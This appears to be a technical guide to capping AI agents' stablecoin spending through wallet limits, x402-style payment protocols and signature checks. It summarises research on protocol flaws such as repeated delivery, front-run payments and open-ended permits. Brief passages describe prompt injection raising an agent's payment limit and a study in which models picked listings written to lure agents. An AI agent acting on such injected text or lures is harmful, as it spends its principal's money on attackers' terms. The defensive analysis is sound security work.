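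A thief who takes over the agent's machine can draw what remains of the period's allowance, and then the full allowance in each new period until the permission ends or the firm revokes it. According to Coinbase, only the account that granted the permission can revoke it. The limit is on the blockchain, so it would still apply if Coinbase's website failed, although the firm might need other software to reach it. Because the manager contract can make the firm's account transfer tokens, a flaw in the contract might expose the whole account and not only the allowance. The firm should therefore keep only a few months' budget in that account.

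A session key is a second key that a smart account accepts for certain actions until the key expires. Alchemy, which sells tools for building wallets, offers session keys with a cap for each token and a list of permitted contracts. Alchemy's command-line tool also requires a maximum amount with every x402 request, which protects against a seller that raises its price. The maximum gives little protection from prompt injection if the agent writes the command, because a deceived agent can enter a higher number.

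ERC-7710, a proposed standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, covers delegations, which the owner signs to let the agent's account act on behalf of the smart account. MetaMask's version lets the owner attach restrictions, such as limits on the payee, the total for the period or the function that the agent calls. A small contract checks each restriction, and the whole transaction fails if any check fails. A delegation with no restrictions gives the agent control of everything in the account.

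ERC-7715 is a companion proposal for requesting such rights. The agent's software asks the wallet for permission to spend, say, 20 USDC a month. The wallet shows the owner the request and grants it if the owner agrees. Because the agent's side drafts the request, the owner should check for missing restrictions as well as read the ones listed.

The methods cover different limits:

| Method | Payee | Each payment | Total over a period | Type of call |
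|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small balance | no | no | only through the refill schedule | no |
| Coinbase wallet for x402 services | any x402 service | yes | per session | x402 payments only |
| Coinbase's Policy Engine | yes, with the right rule | yes, with the right rule | none in the samples | yes |
| Circle agent wallet | yes | yes | day, week and month | by contract address |
| Spend permission | no | no | yes | only transfers to the spender |
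| Session key or delegation | if the owner adds it | if the owner adds it | if the owner adds it | if the owner adds it |

### The $20 data budget in two wallets

In a Circle agent wallet, the main command for the data job would look roughly like this:

```bash
circle wallet limit set \
  --address 0xFirmWallet \
  --policy-type stablecoin \
  --per-tx 0.01 \
  --daily 2 \
  --weekly 6 \
  --monthly 20
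```

The job averages about 67 requests a day, or $0.67, so a daily cap of $2 leaves room for busy days. The command leaves out the blockchain's name so that the limit applies to every Ethereum-type blockchain. Circle creates wallets on all the blockchains it supports, and a limit set only for Base would leave the others at the default of 100 USDC a month.

A second command lists the seller's address, and this one does have to name the blockchain:

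```bash
circle wallet limit set \
  --address 0xFirmWallet \
  --chain BASE \
  --policy-type stablecoin \
  --rule-type recipient-allowlist \
  --targets "[0xDataSeller]"
```

The firm should check that Circle accepts a cap as small as $0.01, because Circle's example uses whole dollars. The cap would block the deposit that batched payments require. If the seller uses batched payments, the firm has to raise the cap to the size of a deposit and allow transfers to the address that receives it.

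For a spend permission, the firm would set these fields:

```json
{
  "account": "0xFirmAccount",
  "spender": "0xAgentAccount",
  "token": "USDC-CONTRACT-ON-BASE",
  "allowance": 20000000,
  "period": 2592000,
  "start": 1798761600,
  "end": 1829865600
}
```

The allowance is in millionths of a dollar because USDC has six decimal places. Ether has 18, and a developer who used 18 out of habit when converting the allowance would authorize $20 trillion a month instead of $20. The period is 30 days, expressed in seconds.

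The permission starts on 1 January 2027 and ends 360 days later, so it covers exactly twelve 30-day periods and allows the intended $240. A 365-day permission would run into a thirteenth period and allow $260.

| | Circle agent wallet | Spend permission |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly budget | $20 | $20 every 30 days |
| Cap on each payment | $0.01 | none |
| Daily cap | $2 | none |
| Payee | the data seller only | none |
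| Expiry | none on the limit; the session ends after 28 days | after 360 days |
| Most the agent can spend within minutes | $2 | $40, around a reset |
| Who enforces it | Circle | the contract |
| Who can change it | anyone with the session and the emailed code | the owner of the firm's account |

The $40 is two periods' allowances and excludes any money already in the agent's account.

The Circle wallet is the better choice for this job because the firm buys from one seller, and the payee list protects against theft better than any cap. The firm should still keep no more than $20 in the wallet, in case Circle's checks fail. Someone has to sign in again every 28 days, or the data purchases will stop. A spend permission makes more sense if the agent buys from many sellers and nobody wants to refill its wallet by hand.

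### Wallets for consumers and small teams

On 4 August 2026 Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, announced wallets for agents. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes an account wallet for the owner and separate virtual wallets for agents. The owner could set an allowance, a list of permitted payees and a maximum transaction size for each virtual wallet. An agent that reached its limit could ask a person for more.

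At the announcement, customers could only reserve a wallet name. Two weeks later, Cloudflare (2026) stated that a reserved name could not send, receive or hold funds. The Monetization Gateway, which lets sellers charge agents through x402, is further along. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, reports that it was in a closed US beta in September, with wide availability planned by early 2027. Cloudflare's blog page announcing the beta still describes the wallets in the future tense, so the example firm cannot rely on one yet.

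InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* raises the question of whether several payments sent at once could together exceed a Cloudflare wallet's allowance. Cloudflare has not published how it handles this, and a firm would want to find out before using the wallet. The article also points out that the three planned controls cannot express rules about a sequence of payments, such as requiring approval for the first purchase from a new seller. The firm's own program would have to enforce such rules.

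PayBox, from the payments company MoonPay, is for people who don't write code. *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* (Roberts, 2026) reports that it was due to go live on 28 July 2026. Users connect it to Claude or ChatGPT and add money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. They can limit it to purchases under $100 or have it notify them before each purchase.

The $100 limit applies to each purchase, so an agent could still make ten purchases of $99. A notification helps only if PayBox waits for an answer, which a user can check with a small test purchase. MoonPay advertises that transactions from the wallet don't need the company's permission, so it matters what enforces the $100 limit. If only software on the agent's side enforces it, a deceived agent might get around it. Until that is clear, a user should treat the whole balance as at risk and load only what the next purchase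 needs.

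## Paying for web requests with x402 and similar protocols

The firm's data wallet has to pay one cent in the middle of a web request. x402 makes this possible using a status code, the number a web server sends with every response, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. Code 402, "Payment Required", was almost unused for decades until x402 added a format for the price and the payment.

### One request for one cent

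Suppose the agent needs one record from the data seller. The client, the program that sends the agent's web requests, handles the payment. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The client requests the record.
2. The server answers 402 and lists the payments it would accept.
3. The client chooses one, and the wallet signs a payment that matches it.
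4. The client repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
5. The server sends the payment to a facilitator for verification. The facilitator checks the signature, amount, recipient and expiry, but moves no money.
6. The server prepares the record.
7. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits it to the blockchain, and the token contract moves the cent.
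8. The server delivers the record.

Servers can change this order. According to x402's developer guide, they can choose between a faster response and a more certain payment, and some deliver right after verification.

In the format of x402's specification, the answer in step 2 would look roughly like this, with placeholders for the addresses:

```json
{
  "x402Version": 2,
  "resource": {"url": "https://data-seller.example/records/17"},
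  "accepts": [
    {
      "scheme": "exact",
      "network": "eip155:8453",
      "asset": "USDC-CONTRACT-ON-BASE",
      "amount": "10000",
      "payTo": "DATA-SELLER-ADDRESS",
      "maxTimeoutSeconds": 60
    }
  ]
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What the client should require |
|---|---|---|
| `resource` | what the payment is for | the address it requested |
| `scheme` | how the seller sets the final amount | `exact` |
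| `network` | the blockchain | Base, which is number 8453 |
| `asset` | the token's contract | USDC on Base |
| `amount` | the price in the token's smallest unit | at most 10000, which is $0.01 in USDC |
| `payTo` | who receives the money | the data seller's known address |
| `maxTimeoutSeconds` | how long the payment may take | at most 60 |

The client has to check the token and the amount together, because an amount of 10000 means $0.01 in a dollar token with six decimal places but $100 in one with two.

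The signed payment contains the firm's address, the seller's address, the amount, the period in which it is valid, and a random number that the token contract accepts only once. The facilitator cannot change any of these, so it cannot take more than the firm signed for. Wang and colleagues point out that the facilitator can still reject a valid payment, delay it, or misreport its status.

Verification resembles a card authorization, but it does not reserve funds, so the wallet could be empty by the time the server asks for settlement. This gap between checking a payment and collecting it explains many of the flaws researchers have found.

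### Fixed prices, maximum prices and deposits

Under the "exact" scheme, the client pays the amount stated in the 402 response. This suits the data job because every record costs one cent.

Under the upto scheme, the client signs for a maximum payment and the seller charges for actual usage up to that amount. A seller of AI-written text might need this, since nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. The seller measures the usage, so the payer should budget for the maximum. If the maximum is $0.05 per request, a $20 budget is only guaranteed to cover 400 requests.

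Providers also disagree about what one upto signature allows. x402's guide describes a maximum for one request, but in the version from thirdweb, which sells blockchain tools, one signature can cover many charges. *Sign once, settle many times with x402* (Verges) gives the example of a user who authorizes $1 and then spends $0.01 a hundred times. The payer's exposure is $1 in either case, but a payer who expects a single charge would not know to keep watching for more after the first response.

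In batch settlement, x402's third scheme, the client pays from a deposit by signing a voucher for each request. Coinbase describes the vouchers as cumulative, so at $0.01 per request the tenth is worth $0.10, and the seller needs only the latest one to collect everything it is owed. The client should check that each voucher exceeds the last by no more than $0.01. A faulty client that signed a $20 voucher for its first request could lose the whole deposit for one record. The firm can limit this loss by depositing $2 at a time.

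For the data job, the client should accept only exact payments unless the firm has chosen batch settlement to reduce fees. According to Coinbase, the client picks a payment option that matches a scheme and network the developer has registered, so if the developer registers only the exact scheme on Base, the client cannot pay any other way. The developer should avoid the setting "eip155:*", which matches every Ethereum-type blockchain, according to the client package's page on Socket.

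### The limits that x402 leaves to the client

In x402, the server sets the price and the recipient, and the protocol has no field for the payer's budget. Version 2 made the price and recipient easier to change. x402's launch announcement describes recipients that vary from one request to the next and prices that depend on what the client asks for. This is useful for a marketplace with many suppliers, but it means the server's second response may have different terms from its first.

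The client therefore needs at least three limits of its own: a price cap for each request, a cap on the total, and a list of recipients. For the data job, the check before each signature could look like this:

```python
def check(offer):
    if offer.scheme != "exact" or offer.network != "eip155:8453":
        return "refuse"
    if offer.asset != USDC_ON_BASE or offer.pay_to != DATA_SELLER:
        return "refuse"
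    if offer.amount > 10_000 or offer.timeout > 60:     # $0.01, one minute
        return "refuse"
    with ledger.lock():
        if ledger.month_total() + offer.amount > 20_000_000:   # $20
            return "ask a person"
        ledger.add(offer.amount)
    return "sign"
```

The lock makes simultaneous requests take turns, so two of them cannot both spend the last cent. The ledger counts a payment when the wallet signs it, not when the seller reports success, because a signed payment can still settle after an error message. If the payment expires and the blockchain shows that it never settled, the program can add its amount back to the budget.

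The price and recipient checks fit well in the custom policies that the client package accepts. The firm should keep the caps and address list in its Circle wallet as a backup, in case someone takes over the agent's machine.

If the seller changes its address, the check will block every payment until someone confirms the new address with the seller and updates the list. This is inconvenient but safer than accepting whatever address the server sends.

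### A loop that keeps paying

An ordinary timeout can make a client pay repeatedly for the same record. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen et al., 2026) describes a facilitator that times out and reports a failed settlement while the payment is still on its way to the blockchain. If the payment then goes through, the seller has the money but has not logged a sale. A client that signs a new payment after each error will pay again, perhaps with the same result.

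Suppose the client makes one attempt and 2,000 retries at $0.01 each, for a total of $20.01. A $20 cap would block only the last payment, saving the firm one cent. The cap saves more only if the loop continues. Without a cap, a loop making one payment a second would empty a $500 wallet in about 14 hours.

| Limit in force | Payments | Loss | Time at one payment a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, with $500 in the wallet | 50,000 | $500 | about 14 hours |
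| $20 a month | 2,000 | $20 | 33 minutes |
| $2 a day as well | 200 | $2 | 3 minutes |
| three payments for any one record | 3 | $0.03 | 3 seconds |

Even with the $20 cap, the firm would have at most one record and no data budget for the rest of the month, so the client should also limit the number of payments per record.

It also helps if the client retries after an error with the same signed payment instead of signing a new one. The token contract accepts each payment's number only once, so under the exact scheme a retry cannot charge the firm twice. If the payment expires, the client should look it up on the blockchain before signing another. If the payment settled but nothing was delivered, the client should stop and report the problem.

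### The Machine Payments Protocol and L402

The Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo also starts with a 402 response. Its core is a draft internet standard, IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), which treats payment as a form of web authentication, like requiring a password to view a private page. The draft defines how a server requests payment and leaves the details of each payment method to separate documents. It expires on 21 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

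A client that can pay by card and by stablecoin needs one spending limit covering both, because a separate $20 limit on each would let it spend $40.

For frequent small payments, the protocol has sessions, in which the client deposits money at the start and signs a rising total as it uses the service, much as in x402's batch settlement. The deposit limits spending within one session, but a deceived agent could open many sessions, so the firm's program should count every deposit towards the month's $20 until the unused part is returned.

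L402 is an older protocol for bitcoin payments over Lightning. The server's 402 response contains an access token and a Lightning invoice. When the client pays the invoice, it receives a secret number that serves as a receipt, then repeats the request with the token and the receipt. A seller can make the token valid for an hour or a hundred requests, so one payment may cover several requests.

Lightning invoices state their price in bitcoin, so a client with a one-cent limit has to convert the price before it pays. It also needs a cap on the fees that the network's intermediaries charge. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that after an L402 client pays, it has no guarantee that the result will arrive or be correct.

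| | x402 | Machine Payments Protocol | L402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of payment | mainly stablecoins | stablecoins, cards, Lightning | bitcoin over Lightning |
| Many small payments | batch settlement | sessions | a reusable access token |
| Who names the price | the server | the server | the server |
| What caps the payer's total | the client or wallet | the client or wallet, and each session's deposit | the client or wallet |

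For the example firm, the seller's choice of protocol will probably settle the matter. The same three limits are necessary whichever it uses.

### When one payment buys several answers

Most of the x402 flaws that researchers have found cost the seller money, not the payer. In the most thoroughly tested flaw, the server doesn't mark a payment as used after verifying it. The blockchain still shows the payment as unspent until settlement, so the server may accept it more than once.

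*Exploiting the Two-Phase Gap in the x402 Protocol for Autonomous AI Payments*, a poster by Hwang and Choi at the 2026 NDSS security conference, reports tests of whether seven public services would deliver more than once for a single payment. Hwang and Choi submitted one valid payment to each service ten times at once. Five services delivered once. A demonstration site delivered four times in one test and five in another, and a service selling blockchain data delivered between two and ten times. The blockchain recorded only one payment in every test.

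In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) ran a larger study, with more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations, mostly on private blockchains and Base's test network. They examined three software kits and four live test services, one of which returned 248 responses for one payment of $0.001 in test money. Ling and colleagues tested Coinbase's facilitator on the real Base network, using their own shop so that nobody else would lose money. In three of 50 rounds, the shop delivered twice for one payment.

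These rates show that the token contract's protection is not enough, because it prevents a second charge but not a second delivery. The rates depend on the number of copies sent and the software receiving them, so they don't measure how often sellers lose money this way.

In essence, all three studies recommend that the server or facilitator mark a payment as used, in one indivisible step, before the server delivers. Hwang and Choi also recommend waiting for blockchain confirmation where possible. On Solana, x402's developers have added a record of recent payments that keeps each one for 120 seconds. Ling and colleagues consider this a partial fix, and neither they nor Hwang and Choi report a complete one.

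### Five properties of a sound payment

Ling and colleagues organised their study around five properties, or invariants, that an x402 system should preserve:

- **Payment integrity:** every delivery has a confirmed payment from the payer to the seller.
- **Value consistency:** the payment covers the price.
- **Context binding:** a payment for one item cannot buy another.
- **Authorization uniqueness:** a payment counts only once.
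- **Execution conservation:** costly work begins only after the money has arrived or is locked.

They then looked for violations in the protocol, in official software kits and in a working system from thirdweb. Repeated delivery violates the fourth property, and the other four classes of flaw violate the rest.

Context binding fails because the signature covers the seller and the amount but not the item. None of the four official Coinbase kits in the study checked this properly. In all 100 trials, a payment for one item bought a different item at the same price. The seller receives the right sum but may lose control over who gets what, so a payment for a public record might open a restricted one. The proposed fix is to include a fingerprint of the whole request in the signature. Until that exists, the firm's own log should record the web address of each item, since the blockchain will show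 only the payment to the seller.

A seller of AI output can lose money in two ways if it delivers answers before collecting payment. On thirdweb's system, the researchers made 50 requests against an allowance of one cent. All 50 received answers, worth about 4.7 cents, but only four payments settled, for about a tenth of a cent. In another test, the system delivered 50 answers in a burst but could settle payment for only five, because it accepted requests faster than it was allowed to collect payments. The seller can prevent both losses by locking the money before delivering the answer, or by withholding the answer until the payment settles.

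The fifth flaw is in pricing, and it can cost either side money. Many AI models produce hidden "thinking" text before they answer. The seller pays for that text, but a price based only on the visible answer doesn't account for it. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller from 1 to 9 cents to produce, and the seller charges P cents. An honest customer with a cheap request pays P times what it costs the seller, while a customer who provokes the most hidden work costs the seller 9/P times the price. These two ratios multiply to 9 whatever the price, so the larger is at least 3, the square root of 9.

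At a price of 3 cents, the honest customer pays three times the cost, and the worst request costs the seller three times what the customer pays. Any other price makes one of these ratios worse. In general, if hidden work can be up to Θ times as large as the visible answer, and both cost the same per word, at least one of the ratios is √(1+Θ) or more. A seller can avoid this only by charging for the hidden work or limiting it. Buyers of AI output can expect some sellers to charge more to protect themselves.

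Ling and colleagues also built defences for sellers, including limits on each session, prices that allow for hidden work, and settlement at intervals during a long answer. No attack succeeded in 500 trials, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.6%. The defences added 28 milliseconds to a typical request. They do not fix context binding, which needs a change to the signed message.

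### When the payer loses

The most direct loss to a payer in *Five Attacks* occurs when someone other than the facilitator submits the payment. The signature doesn't restrict who may submit it, so anyone who sees the signed payment in transit can submit it first. The seller still receives the money, but the facilitator's attempt then fails and the server withholds the data. In a live test, the payer lost 0.0001 test USDC and received another 402 response.

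The signature fixes the recipient and the amount, so the stranger gains nothing and the firm loses one cent at a time. The seller could also correct the mistake by checking the blockchain for the payment before refusing the request. Li, Wang and Wang recommend a stronger fix, in which only the facilitator named in the signature can submit the payment. They found this rule in x402's contract for upto payments but not in its contract for exact payments.

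Cantina's security audit, *Coinbase x402*, found a flaw in the upto contract. The payer's signature covered the maximum amount but not the final charge, so someone else could settle the payment first. Cantina rated the risk as low and lists the flaw as fixed.

Reusable upto authorizations can cost the payer more. Ling and colleagues found that someone who copied one could spend what remained of it, and the attack worked in all ten trials. With a $1 authorization and a price of $0.01 a call, a thief could make up to 99 calls. The example firm avoids this by signing only exact payments.

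A payer can also lose money by choosing the wrong seller. *Five Attacks* tested three language models on simulated listings of paid services in 12 categories. When each category included one listing written to attract agents, the models chose it between 68.8% and 71.8% of the time. In a separate test with five ordinary fake listings in each category, they chose a fake 60.2% of the time. The study proposes that directories check what sellers write and make mass registration harder. The payer's recipient list is a more dependable defence, because it limits the agent to sellers that a person has approved.

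*Five Attacks* also reports that a server that delivers before a payment is final went unpaid up to 5.18% of the time. This is weak evidence about real blockchains, because it comes from a simulation that assumed a 5% chance of losing a recent payment. The researchers saw no such loss on Base's test network. Their test of caches, which store copies of web pages to speed up delivery, is more convincing. One common server program gave a stored copy of a paid answer to all 1,000 visitors who hadn't paid. When the seller marked the answer as not to be stored, none of them received it.

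| Flaw | Who loses | State of repair |
|---|---|---|
| One payment buys several answers | seller | partial fix on Solana |
| A payment for one item buys another | seller | proposed; none reported |
| Requests exceed an upto allowance | seller | proposed; none reported |
| Someone copies a reusable authorization | payer | proposed; none reported |
| Delivery outpaces settlement | seller | proposed; none reported |
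| The price ignores hidden AI work | seller or payer | sellers can reduce the gap, not remove it |
| Delivery before the payment is final | seller | the seller can wait; no general fix reported |
| A stranger submits the payment first | payer | rule present for upto, absent for exact in the tests |
| A cache gives away paid answers | seller | the seller can switch off storage; no general fix reported |
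| Misleading listings attract agents | payer | proposed; none reported |

Ling and colleagues reported their first four classes of flaw to Coinbase in November 2025 and to thirdweb in January 2026. Li, Wang and Wang also reported problems to Coinbase. A flaw may have been fixed even if these studies don't report a repair, so a seller should test its current software.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of x402 transactions, against eight security rules. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the researchers found 31 vulnerabilities in total. They confirmed that theft was possible in one case, where the money at risk belonged to the facilitator. By 6 February 2026, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six of the vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

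The seller usually chooses the facilitator. The payer can choose the seller, and it can look up its own payments on the blockchain instead of relying on the facilitator's reports.

### Tying payment to delivery

A dishonest seller can take the cent and send nothing, or send invented data, without exploiting any of these flaws. None of the limits above would stop the first such payment. Li, Wang and Wang do not study fully malicious sellers.

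A402 is a proposed design in which the seller would be paid if and only if the customer receives the result. The customer's money sits in a deposit, and the seller runs its service in protected hardware that can prove to others which program is running. For each request, the seller first receives an incomplete signature for the payment. To collect the money, it must complete the signature, which reveals a secret tied to the result.

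The A402 prototype handled 2,875 requests a second, with a delay of about 0.35 seconds. Its guarantee assumes that nobody can break the protected hardware, although researchers have often found ways to extract secrets from such chips. It also proves only that the agreed program ran, not that the data it returned was accurate. Sellers would have to move their services onto special hardware, which is hard to justify for one-cent sales. The firm can get most of the benefit by having its client stop after three paid requests without a usable answer, at a cost of $0.03.

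The case for holding the money until delivery is stronger for a hotel booking. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) points out that none of x402's three schemes has a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver, and proposes one. In the proposed scheme, the payer's stablecoins go into a contract, and an operator releases them to the hotel after evidence of a confirmed booking. If the deadline passes first, the payer can take the money back without anyone's permission.

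The timing needs care, because a hotel might confirm a room just as the payer reclaims the money. The proposal therefore sets an earlier deadline for the booking:

**booking deadline = end of the hold − (time to send the payment + time to enter a block + time to become final + clock error)**

If the hold ends at 18:00 and those four delays could total two minutes, the hotel must confirm by 17:58. The contract does not pay if the hotel confirms later.

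The operator still decides when to release the money. If it releases the money without a real booking, the payer has to seek a refund, and the evidence shows only what the hotel's system reported. The proposal comes from XDC AI, which would run the operator in the first version, and includes no measurements from a working system. The firm should keep paying for the hotel by card, because a card already provides a hold before payment and a way to dispute the charge afterwards.

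## What a wallet signature allows beyond the payment shown

In an example from You and colleagues, someone asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte, for at most $25 in USDC, by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit, a message that grants an allowance instead of making a payment. The permit contains the shop's address, an amount of 25 USDC and a deadline of Friday, so every detail on the wallet's screen matches the request. But the permit makes the shop the spender, the party that may draw the money. The shop can send the $25 to any address at any later time, and so can a thief who steals the shop's key a month later.

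The deadline is misleading because it applies only to submitting the permit. Under *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020), the standard for permits, the token contract checks that the permit arrives by the deadline and then records an allowance with no expiry date. *ERC-8255* (Salem, 2026), a draft standard for allowances that expire, calls for wallets to show the permit's deadline and the allowance's expiry separately. Even a token that adopted the draft would keep the allowance open for a default period after submission. In the draft's test cases that period is one day, so the allowance from a permit submitted late on Friday could still be used on Saturday.

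A permit for one data request would put little at risk. Each new permit for the same spender replaces the previous allowance, so the data seller could draw at most one cent on the latest permit. An unlimited allowance is much riskier, because the spender could draw on every refill of the wallet until the firm revoked the allowance.

### Everything a signature makes possible

A wallet therefore has to consider everything that others could do with a signature, including things the agent never mentioned. You et al. call this the authority closure, which is the set of all sequences of transfers that someone holding the signed message could cause without another signature from the payer. They assume that the agent, the merchant, the facilitator and the spender may all be hostile, and that any of them may wait, split the amount or submit the message repeatedly.

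The payer's approved terms, or mandate, define a second set. Let the mandate M name a blockchain, a token, a set of payees Y, a cap κ and a period from t₀ to t₁. M allows a sequence of transfers on that blockchain, in that token, if:

- every recipient belongs to Y
- every transfer happens between t₀ and t₁
- the amounts add up to at most κ

If σ is the signed message and Auth(σ) its authority closure, the signature respects the mandate when

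**Auth(σ) ⊆ Allowed(M)**

In words, every sequence of transfers that the signature makes possible must be one that the mandate allows.

For the coffee purchase, Allowed(M) includes $25 to Bean & Byte on Thursday, two payments of $10, and no payment at all. Auth(σ) includes all of these and $25 to a stranger in March, and that extra sequence makes the permit unsafe. A message that could move no money would also pass the test, so passing doesn't mean that the purchase will work.

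### What each type of signature fixes

Ethereum standards appear with the prefix EIP or ERC and the same number, so an EIP-2612 permit is the permit that Lundfall defines. The main types differ like this:

| Signature | Recipient | Total | Time of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a spender | open | fixed, unless unlimited | open until revoked |
| EIP-2612 permit | open | fixed, unless unlimited | open until revoked |
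| EIP-3009 transfer | fixed | fixed, usable once | fixed |
| Permit2 allowance | open | fixed, unless unlimited | fixed by its own expiry |
| Permit2 transfer without a witness | open | a maximum, usable once | fixed |
| Permit2 transfer with a witness | fixed, if the spender's contract obeys the witness | a maximum, usable once | fixed |
| ERC-7710 delegation | fixed only if the owner adds a restriction | the same | the same |

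You et al. prove that a signature can keep spending within a mandate with named payees, a cap and an expiry only if it fixes the recipient, the total and the time. If the recipient is open, a thief can send the money to someone outside the mandate. If the total is open, the thief can keep drawing past the cap, and if the time is open, the thief can wait and draw after the mandate expires. An approval or an EIP-2612 permit leaves the recipient open, so no choice of amount or deadline can make it safe.

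The EIP-3009 transfer, which Ethereum's *ERC-3009* defines, is the single-use signed payment that x402 normally uses for USDC.

Permit2, a contract from the token exchange developer Uniswap, allows payment by signature with tokens that don't support it themselves. The payer first approves Permit2, usually for an unlimited amount, and Permit2 then moves tokens when the payer signs further messages. Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* describes reusable allowances, which have a deadline for submitting the signed message and a separate expiry for spending. Uniswap's *Signature Transfer* describes one-time payments, in which the payer signs a message specifying the token, a maximum amount and a deadline, and the spender specifies the recipient when collecting the payment.

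ChainSecurity's *Uniswap Permit2 Audit* notes that only the spender named in the signature can use it. A stranger who has copied the message therefore can't use it, but a thief who controls the spender can still redirect the money. Uniswap also warns that an attacker can redirect a payment through a spender contract that acts for any caller.

A witness is extra data that the payer signs with the message, such as the seller's address. Permit2 checks that nobody has changed the witness, but the spender's contract determines how it is used. x402's settlement contract pays the address in the witness. A look-alike contract could accept the same message and ignore that address, so the wallet also has to recognise the spender.

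Delegations carry a similar risk. If an owner restricts a delegation to one recipient but still lets the agent call the token's approval function, the recipient could get an allowance instead of a payment and send the tokens anywhere. To prevent this, the owner also has to limit the delegation to the transfer function.

### Why the usual checks miss these powers

You et al. tested the usual checks on 2,130 generated objects of 13 types. Some were correct, and others had a fault such as a look-alike address or a deadline that was too late. The researchers then ran 62,979 short programs on local copies of the contracts, which tried to use the objects to collect the money late, twice or at another address. They found that 1,680 objects allowed a transfer outside the mandate and the other 450 did not.

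| Check | Unauthorized objects accepted |
|---|---|
| The displayed payee, amount, token and blockchain match | 570 of 1,680 |
| The same, and the displayed expiry is within the mandate | 295 of 1,680 |
| Addresses are on an allow-list, and the amount, token and blockchain match | 646 of 1,680 |
| A simulation of the intended payment looks correct | 840 of 1,680 |
| The same, and no allowance remains afterwards | 630 of 1,680 |
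| An x402 facilitator compares the payment with the mandate's terms | 120 of 780 |
| An x402 facilitator compares it with terms the merchant wrote | 690 of 780 |

Matching the displayed fields does not show what the signature allows, because the same field can have different effects in different contracts. "25 USDC, Bean & Byte, Friday" fully describes an EIP-3009 transfer. In a permit, the shop is the spender, and Friday is only the last day to submit it.

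A simulation runs the intended payment on a copy of the blockchain and shows how the balances would change. A permit changes no balance, so the simulation shows no problem. In one test, a permit for 285.09 USDC passed the simulation, the allow-list, and the check of fields and expiry. A hostile program then moved the money to another address almost 32 days after the signature, 30 days after the mandate had expired. A check for leftover allowances would have caught this permit, but it would miss a delegation that remains usable after one correct payment. x402 has this weakness because its specification relies entirely on simulation to verify delegations.

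The facilitator never receives the mandate. It compares the signature with the seller's own price and address, so if a dishonest seller quotes too much, a signature for that amount passes. Even when the researchers gave the facilitator honest terms, it accepted some deadlines that were too late because it compared them only with the current time.

A careful firm might combine field matching, including expiry, with an address allow-list. In the tests, 265 unauthorized objects passed both. They were not equally dangerous:

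- 90 were permits or Permit2 signatures that let someone redirect the money, spend it late, or both.
- 30 were pairs of signatures for one purchase, as when a client signs again after an error, so the seller could collect twice.
- 90 became valid before the approved period began.
- 55 missed a limit by a tiny margin, such as a few millionths of a dollar.

An early start hardly matters when the payer signs at the moment of purchase, so the 120 objects in the first two groups measure the danger better than the full 265. These figures don't estimate how often agents request bad signatures, because the researchers chose the faults and generated 30 objects for each fault and type.

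The definition may be too strict for a seller the payer trusts. If Bean & Byte draws its $25 and sends it to its account at an exchange, the shop has still received its money. You et al. also ran a relaxed version that counts such a transfer as payment, and only 60 of the 1,680 objects became acceptable. Some Permit2 signatures can pass that version, but the coffee permit still fails because its allowance never expires.

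### A checker that follows the contract code

Closure, a program by You et al., works out what the receiving contract would let others do with a signature. It determines the blockchain, token, possible recipients, maximum total and period, then compares them with the mandate. If it doesn't recognize the contract, it assumes the worst case and refuses. Closure rejected all 1,680 unauthorized objects and accepted the 450 authorized ones. Its median decision time was at most 12 millionths of a second for every type of object.

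In another test, which used the standard x402 client on a local blockchain, the buyer had approved 25 USDC for one shop, but the client's own limit was 40 USDC. When the shop requested 26 USDC, Closure blocked the payment before the wallet signed.

The perfect score warrants some caution because the same four researchers at the University of Notre Dame wrote the checker, the test objects and the hostile programs. When the checker and the tests disagreed during development, the researchers traced each case through the contract code and always found the fault in the tests. Their examples are convincing. In one, the tests had let a signed transaction run twice, which a blockchain would not allow. But if the checker and the tests both missed the same problem, they would have agreed, and the researchers would not have investigated.

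Two further experiments reduce this concern but do not remove it. In the first, a program that composes its own attacks found violations in 49 of 56 unauthorized objects and in none of the objects that Closure had accepted. In the second, the researchers weakened Closure's rules in 22 ways, and the tests detected all but one of the changes, which made no practical difference. Both experiments used the researchers' own test objects, so a repetition by another team would be stronger evidence than a larger run. The finding about permits is more secure because anyone can confirm it by reading Lundfall's standard.

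Closure also relies on someone to translate the merchant and dollar amount in an AP2 mandate into an address and a token amount. If the address is wrong, Closure will approve a payment to the wrong party.

### Payments that anyone can submit

An EIP-3009 transfer fixes the recipient, the total and the time, but it leaves two things open: who submits the payment and which order it pays for. These are central to *Signed but Unbound*, a second preprint by the same four researchers. Its authority gap is the set of things that a signature allows and the mandate does not:

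**authority gap = Auth(σ) \ Allowed(M)**

The mandate is stricter than a spending cap. It allows one payment of an exact amount, for one order, and only a named party may submit it. For example, a spender who draws a $10 allowance in two halves stays within a $10 cap but violates the mandate.

The researchers compared 12 ways of authorizing a payment against nine kinds of violation, such as paying the wrong recipient or paying late. They predicted each result from the contracts' rules, then tested 106 of the 108 combinations with 300 random mandates each, on local copies of code in use on Base. All 31,800 trials matched the predictions, but the 300 results within each combination were identical, so the evidence amounts to 106 separate checks. Here too, the same people wrote the predictions, the attacks and the scoring.

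For x402's usual EIP-3009 payment, seven of the nine attempted violations failed every time. The other two always succeeded. A stranger could submit the payment, and a seller that checked only the payee and amount would accept it for another order at the same price.

The researchers sampled 26,653 EIP-3009 payments in USDC on Base between May and November 2026 and found that anyone holding the signature could have submitted 98.7% of them. The signature fixes the payee and the amount, so someone who stole it could only pay the seller the agreed amount, and only once.

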